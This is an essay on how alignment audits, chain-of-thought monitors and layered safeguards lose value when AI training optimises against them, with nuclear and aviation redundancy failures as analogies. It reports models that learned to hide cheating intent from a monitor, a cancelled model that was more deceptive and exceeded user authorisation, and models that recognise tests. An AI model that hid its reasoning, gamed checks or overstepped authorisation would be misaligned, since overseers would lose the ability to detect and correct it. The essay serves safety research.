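### How many rounds can the checks survive?

Samuel Bowman of Anthropic worries that each round of his loop puts a little selection pressure on the audits, so the model that finally passes may be one that evades them. He thinks excellent versions of all his proposed audits could plausibly remain effective for thousands of rounds, but with only two or three audits and some bad luck, they could fail within a handful.

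One way to make these estimates precise is to assume the worst, that every attempt produces an unsafe system. The loop can then end only with a false pass, and the probability that this happens within n rounds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the false-pass rate of all the audits together. Suppose that each audit misses one unsafe system in five, independently of the others. Six audits then have a combined q of 0.000064, and the chance of a false pass stays below 10% for about 1,600 rounds. Three audits last 13 rounds, and two audits pass the 10% mark in the third round. Bowman's estimates are therefore reasonable if the audits really are independent. If six audits overlap so much that they are only as effective as three independent ones, they last 13 rounds as well.

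The worst case overstates the risk for a developer whose training often works, because training will usually produce a safe system and end the loop early. Bowman acknowledges that any estimate depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with.

But the calculation also understates the danger of Bowman's loop because it treats each attempt as an independent draw, whereas the developer changes the training in response to what the audits found. Such a change can make the next system safer by removing the fault, but it may instead remove only the sign of the fault, which leaves the system just as unsafe and harder to catch.

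Suppose the audits catch a faulty system every time until a repair removes or hides the fault. If each repair has a 20% chance of removing the fault and a 10% chance of hiding it, two-thirds of the systems that eventually pass are safe, however many rounds that takes. If the developer reduces the chance of hiding the fault to 2%, the proportion rises to 91%. The proportion depends on the ratio of repairs that remove the fault to repairs that hide it, so an outsider can learn little from the number of rounds without also knowing what the developer changed after each failure.

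### Training a system to pass

MacDermott also considers a developer who adds a penalty for failing the test to the score that guides training, instead of saving the test for the end. Training adjusts a model's internal settings to improve that score. MacDermott assumes that a misaligned model which fails needs only a small adjustment to pass while staying misaligned, but a much larger one to become aligned. Training would then probably make the small adjustment. Nearly every misaligned model would pass, so q would rise from 0.1 towards 1, and a model that passed would have only its original one in ten chance of being aligned. MacDermott admits that this is a judgement about how training is likely to go, whereas the even chance for a developer who retrains until a model passes follows from the arithmetic.

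He compares the two methods to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, so the first person to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing which sentence he will ask for, and the first passer-by looks up the translation. Bob's question is the same as Alice's, but it no longer identifies French speakers because people can prepare for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

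*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects that training on a check changes s as well as q, so a developer can gain from training that makes the check less informative if it also improves the systems enough. Passing MacDermott's test multiplies the odds of alignment by nine, which raises a 10% probability to 50%. Training that made the test useless would still leave the developer better off if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%.

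That is a large improvement to expect from one test, but it is not absurd. A model's values may be easier to shape early in training, before it is capable enough to fake a good result. A check that a finished model could easily evade might still help if developers applied it to a much weaker version. They could then no longer use it as evidence about the finished model, though it might not have been much use for that anyway.

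A check's value also depends heavily on whether it measures a necessary condition exactly or only approximates it. If developers train a system to accept shutdown, and it does so in every situation, they have secured that condition and lose only the evidence a pass gave about the system's other properties. But if the check only measures behaviour in a particular set of shutdown trials, the system may behave well only in those trials. Some checks could even make systems worse. For instance, penalising a model for confessing mistakes punishes an honest model with a few faults more than a dishonest one that never admits any.

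Money is another reason to train on a check. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so a developer needs between five and six attempts on average. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* uses a hypothetical cost of $10 billion per training run, which would bring the average total to about $56 billion. A developer who could afford only three attempts would have a 55% chance of all three models failing, and would then be under great pressure to use one of them anyway.

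### What happens to a model's written reasoning

The most closely studied case of training against a check involves a model's chain of thought. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. Developers may therefore be tempted to penalise a model whenever its reasoning reveals a bad intention.

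In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks it could pass by cheating, and penalized it when a monitor flagged an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The model learned to cheat without making its intention obvious there. The monitor had worked well before this training, but afterwards the absence of a flag was no longer good evidence that the model had done the task honestly.

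That was an early result in one setting, and it doesn't show that all training on written reasoning has this effect. The incentives in Baker and colleagues' experiment conflicted, because cheating still earned a reward and only admitting it brought a penalty. A later paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, suggests that this conflict makes the reasoning harder to monitor. Training that shapes a model's reasoning without opposing what its answers are rewarded for seems much less likely to do so.

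In 2026, researchers from OpenAI and three universities tested whether models can disguise their reasoning on purpose by giving them rules to follow while they reasoned, such as not using a certain word. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026), most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, although they were far better at following such rules in their final answers. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced their control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten. This is reassuring about a model that decides to hide its plans in the middle of a task, but less so about training against a monitor, because training can change how a model reasons without any deliberate effort on its part.

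Companies have also accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the training signal. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that Anthropic did this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, in at least the company's second such incident. OpenAI later found that some of its graders, the AI systems that score a model's work during training, had been able to read the reasoning of several recent models.

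OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect. Its graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and its measure of how well monitors could follow the models stayed fairly constant. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft, largely agreed. The reviewer said that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused.

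The remaining concern is rare events. Suppose a model mentions a misaligned goal in one affected transcript out of every 1,000, and the grader marks down only those transcripts. Average scores would barely move, but over a very large training run the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood Research put the chance of something like this at roughly 3%. The model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, so monitors would keep most of their value as a protective layer. The greater loss would be the evidence that the model was misaligned, which would have disappeared before anyone saw it.

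OpenAI had also run experiments in which more of this training did not noticeably change the models' reasoning. Redwood Research found these persuasive for the properties OpenAI measured, but said a model's willingness to mention bad intentions could be more sensitive to the training than other properties. It also noted that OpenAI's case would not convince a reader who assumed the company was choosing evidence selectively.

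### Keeping the graders away from the evidence

The simplest precaution is to deny the training process access to the information the monitor uses. In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI said automated graders should not have access to a model's chain of thought, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the same guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, with a limit above which training cannot continue.

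If the reasoning is hidden from the grader, it may reward an answer without noticing that the model cheated to get it. Hiding the reasoning also gives incomplete protection. Redwood Research describes evidence that training on a model's answers can affect its reasoning, even if no grader reads the reasoning. Models trained on the outputs of earlier models may also inherit habits of concealment. The reviewer thought both effects could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warned against focusing too much on that mistake. Still, the accidents at both companies show that a rule against grading the reasoning is not enough unless someone verifies that the training software follows it. OpenAI discovered its lapses only after building a system to look for them.

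### Held-out checks

Developers can apply the same principle to any check by keeping it out of training and using it only to judge the result. Machine-learning researchers routinely do this with a *held-out* set of examples, which they reserve for measuring how well a model performs on data it was not trained on.

A held-out check keeps its value only if it differs enough from the checks used in training. Suppose that s is 0.5 and a developer has two checks, each passed by every safe system and one in ten unsafe ones. Training on one check raises its false-pass rate to 1. If the other check is unaffected, a system that passes it still has a 0.91 probability of being safe. But if the two checks rely on similar signs, the training might also raise the held-out check's false-pass rate, perhaps to 0.5, and the probability of safety after a pass would then be only 0.67. A developer could estimate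 this effect by training a faulty model against one check and measuring how much worse the others become at catching the remaining misbehaviour.

Developers who hold a check back from training give up whatever good it might have done there, which is a significant loss if the check is among the best available. A held-out check also loses value with use, because when a system fails it and the developer changes the training as a result, the next system is partly a product of that check. Bowman therefore suggests finding new checks to introduce late in the process, and thinks this becomes more desirable the more rounds of changes the developer has needed.

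Real use can supply some of these new checks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and used the failures to design new tests and improve the model's training before restoring limited access. Passing those tests would be decent evidence that the known failures have become rarer in the improved model. It would be weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet, because the same incidents shaped both the tests and the training.

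### Fixing causes and limiting attempts

When a system fails a check, the safest response is usually to find out why. Bowman's examples of causes are an automatically scored task that rewards the wrong thing, which developers can redesign, and a batch of badly labelled data, which they can remove. Both repairs remove the cause of the bad behaviour, whereas penalising the behaviour itself gives the model an incentive to avoid detection. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* adds that a developer with a good check and several attempts should use the failures to learn which training ideas to abandon, because this works better than drawing from the same list of ideas until one passes.

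Such an investigation is slow and may require discarding much of an expensive training run. Bowman accepts that the evidence will often be ambiguous, since no test clearly separates a mistake from a deliberate pattern of bad behaviour. He also lists findings that should make developers doubt the checks themselves, such as internal signs that a model is reasoning carefully about how to evade them. After a finding like that, repairing the model and rerunning the same checks would be a poor response.

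A developer can also limit the number of attempts in advance. With the numbers in the table above, a developer who wants at least a 70% probability of safety should stop after two failures, because a pass on the third attempt would give only 63%. This rule sometimes leads the developer to abandon a good training method. If s is 0.5, the first two attempts would still both fail about 20% of the time. If s is 0.05, the rule stops the search 73% of the time. A stricter check, or good evidence that the developer had fixed the cause of each failure, would allow more attempts at the same level of confidence.

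Any of these rules can delay a release, which a company can accept more easily if it isn't losing a race. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the company hopes to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and build later models from it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and that this slows its releases. If a successor passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, outsiders will need to know what OpenAI changed in the training and whether the new model also passed tests that played no part in those changes.

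## Can adding a layer make a system less safe?

A layer that fails whenever the others do adds no protection, and a layer can also cause harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could backfire in three ways. Extra components can create failures that bring down the whole system, people can rely on one another to stay vigilant, and an organisation that feels protected can take more risks.

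### A safety device that caused a meltdown

Fermi 1 was an experimental reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium. In 1959, according to Touran (2022), engineers added zirconium liners beneath the core to limit the damage if the reactor lost its coolant. On 5 October 1966, radiation alarms went off while the reactor was running at about 30% power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* explains that two of the six liners had come loose and the flowing sodium had pinned them against the bottom of the core. They blocked about 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted. Michigan News Source reports that nobody was hurt but the reactor stood idle for nearly four years.

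Workers never replaced the missing liners. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, engineers had since concluded that the liners guarded against an impossible accident, a complete loss of coolant flow. The liners had therefore added a way for the reactor to melt without providing the protection they were meant to.

Suppose an accident has probability p without a certain layer. The layer would miss a share m of those accidents, and it causes a new accident with probability r. If these probabilities are small, adding the layer makes the system safer only if

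p(1 − m) > r

For the Fermi 1 liners, p turned out to be zero, so any chance of their coming loose was too much.

Sagan's own example was jet engines, where p is real but r can be larger. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, an explosion occurs on 2.0% of flights and both engines fail without exploding on another 0.8%, so the total risk is 2.8%. With four engines, the aircraft almost never loses all thrust, but the risk of an explosion alone is 3.9%. Boeing used the same reasoning to argue that its 777, which had far more reliable engines, was safer with two.

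In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 blew up. The two remaining engines provided enough thrust, but fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's controls.

### People who leave it to each other

A pump runs the same with or without a spare beside it, but a person may be less careful when someone else is doing the same job. In 1994, two US fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. Both pilots were supposed to confirm what the helicopters were. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, recounts that the second pilot could not get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

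Sagan illustrated this effect, which he called *social shirking*, with a model of a guard force. One guard working alone stops 75% of attacks, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. The force does best with two guards and becomes useless with six. In a reply, Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that nobody had measured how strong the effect is. He recalculated the results with each new guard reducing the others' effectiveness by a percentage of its current value:

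| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn's versions are more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces that are evidently of some use. He also gave reasons why more guards might work better. Some guards at American plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force can also keep two people on every critical task, so one traitor cannot act alone. Bunn accepted Sagan's warning but noted that it doesn't show that any particular plant has too many guards.

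### Taking more risk because there is a backup

The joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that the cold would slow the first seal. Thiokol's four senior managers supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold stiffened both seals, hot gas escaped, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew.

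Sagan saw this as *overcompensation*, and Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his account at length. Many people instead blame the decision on pressure to launch on schedule, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan thought that NASA's rules and culture had gradually made dangerous conditions seem normal. These explanations are compatible, but Sagan's is the one that best accounts for why the managers changed their minds when they did.

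Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force with each of Sagan's mechanisms in turn. Only shared failures, modelled as terrorists infiltrating the guards, reduced security on their own. Shirking reduced the benefit of adding guards and made infiltration worse. Overcompensation alone did not make security collapse, but the organisation used up its safety gains by opening more risky facilities. Ghaffarzadegan had no real security data to calibrate the model, so the simulation is better evidence about how the mechanisms interact than about how large their effects are. He recommended expanding supervision along with the guard force.

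### Do more safeguards make accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a broader argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In some systems, parts interact in ways nobody planned, and trouble in one part spreads to others before operators can understand what is happening. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because he thought they were bound to happen eventually. Adding safeguards adds parts and connections, which makes the system harder to understand. He thought the space shuttle's many backups had made its behaviour mysterious even to its designers.

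Backups also need something to manage them. When an aircraft engine fails, for example, a sensor has to detect the failure, and a computer or pilot has to shut down the correct engine and compensate for the lost thrust. Downer notes that engineers cannot keep adding backups for this management system, because those would need managing too. Bloomfield and Rushby expect a related problem in AI. Many disasters come from unexpected interactions between components that each work as specified, and an AI system that uses ordinary language can become entangled with the people and organisations around it in ways its developers don't anticipate.

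Civil aviation is the best reply to Perrow. Airliners have backups for almost every critical system, and they are about as safe in service as regulators predict, so the added complexity evidently doesn't have to cancel out the benefit of layers.

But aviation's safety record is not due to layers alone. Downer argues that regulators rely less on calculations about backups than on experience with earlier aircraft, and insist that new designs closely resemble old ones. AGI developers will have no comparable history, and each new model may differ from the last in ways that matter. So although aviation's record is a good reason to think that layers can work, it is a weaker reason to expect them to work the first time.

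Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think Perrow was right about redundancy but too pessimistic about safety, because engineers have other options. They can remove a hazard, simplify the design, or loosen the connections between parts. Air traffic controllers, for instance, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues rank backups and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. An AI developer could follow their advice by denying an agent access to a database it doesn't need, instead of adding a monitor to watch how the agent uses it.

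### When a pass is mistaken for safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the fire started when leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe.

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to extracts from Haddon-Cave's 2009 review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The people responsible for it assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the work largely as paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss, as Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports.

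A safe aircraft would very probably have a good record, but a dangerous one might too. If a fault destroys one aircraft in a fleet every 50 years on average, the fleet still has a 55% chance of going 30 years without such a loss. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case treated a good record as proof of safety, though many unsafe aircraft would pass the same check.

Developers could easily make the same mistake with an AGI that passes its shutdown tests, especially if the managers who decide on its release see only a one-line summary. Suppose that 10% of systems are unsafe, that each of these would cause harm unless stopped, and that a monitor stops half of them. The risk of harm is 5%. The developer then adds a check that every safe system and half of the unsafe ones pass. After a pass, the risk with the monitor still in place is about 2.6%. If the developer removes the monitor as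 unnecessary, the risk rises to 5.3%, higher than before anyone ran the check. If nine in ten unsafe systems passed the check, the risk without the monitor would be 9.1%.

OpenAI could have made this mistake with its long-horizon model if it had relaxed other safeguards because of good results on the tests that missed the model's misbehaviour. But it had kept access limited, so this case differs from the Nimrod.

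### What an extra layer costs

Even a layer that never causes an accident uses money, computing power and people's attention. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* points out that the Nimrod safety case took resources away from managing the aircraft's safety. Bunn cites interviews suggesting that the rush to add guards after 2001 left some American plants with overtired guards, shorter training and less thorough background checks.

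False alarms are another drawback of adding layers. In 1989, the crew of a British Midland airliner shut down the wrong engine, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. Cockpit gauges had indicated the mistake, but according to Downer, the pilot disregarded them because gauges of that type had a reputation for being unreliable.

Extra monitors can also overwhelm the people who review their alarms. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. A monitor flags 90 of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones, which makes about 10,000 alarms, and the company has just enough reviewers to examine them all. It then adds a second, independent monitor with the same error rates. Together the monitors flag 99 harmful actions but raise about 20,000 alarms. If the reviewers examine half of these at random, they find only about 50 harmful actions, compared with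 90 before. If they start with the actions that both monitors flagged, they find about 90, the same as with one monitor. To benefit from the second monitor, the company would have to hire more reviewers or adjust the monitors to raise fewer false alarms.

Developers should therefore compare a new layer with the other things they could do for the same cost. Suppose a hazard arises on 1% of occasions and the existing safeguard misses one in ten:

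| Option | Harmful occasions per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 100 |
| Add a weak layer that stops 20% of what the safeguard misses | 80 |
| Add the same layer, if it also causes harm once in 4,000 occasions | 105 |
| Improve the existing safeguard so that it misses one in 20 | 50 |

To reduce failures as much as halving the existing safeguard's failures would, a new layer would have to stop half of what that safeguard misses and cause no harm of its own. A weak layer can still be the better choice if the existing safeguard is already so good that halving its failures would be very expensive, or if the new layer catches a type of failure that the existing safeguard never will.

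### Rules for adding a layer

Before adding a layer, a developer should describe the accidents it could cause as well as those it could prevent. For example, an automatic cut-off for an AI that runs a power grid might trip by mistake and cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. If nobody can describe a realistic accident that the layer would stop, the developer should probably leave it out, as Fermi 1's operators eventually did with the liners.

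Shirking is harder to prevent, but it helps if each reviewer records a verdict before seeing anyone else's and if "I couldn't tell" counts as an objection. Under that rule, the second fighter pilot's report would have stopped the attack. Different people should also look after different layers. Downer describes an airliner whose engines failed because the same maintenance staff had left the oil-line seals out of all three. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

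To prevent overcompensation, developers can set the standard for each layer as if the others did not exist. A leak past the first O-ring would then count as a failure even if the second one held. Similarly, if a monitor catches an AI agent attempting sabotage, the developer should treat the attempt as a failure of the agent's training.

Anyone who reports that a system passed a safety test should also say what the test doesn't show. For an off switch, the report might read: "The system stopped in all 500 trials. We did not test whether operators would notice a reason to stop it, or whether it would behave the same way if it believed nobody was watching." A manager who reads the second sentence is less likely to cancel the monitoring.

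Finally, developers should test the layers together. American nuclear plants do this with mock attacks, held at each plant about once every three years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*. Bunn recommends using the results to study how the size of a guard force affects its performance. He warns that guards know when they are being tested, so they may be less inclined to leave the work to others than on an ordinary night. AI developers face the same difficulty with human reviewers, and with any model that can recognise a test. Joint tests also can't confirm very low failure rates. But an unannounced drill can show whether an alarm reaches someone able and willing to switch the system off, which separate tests of the alarm and the switch would not.
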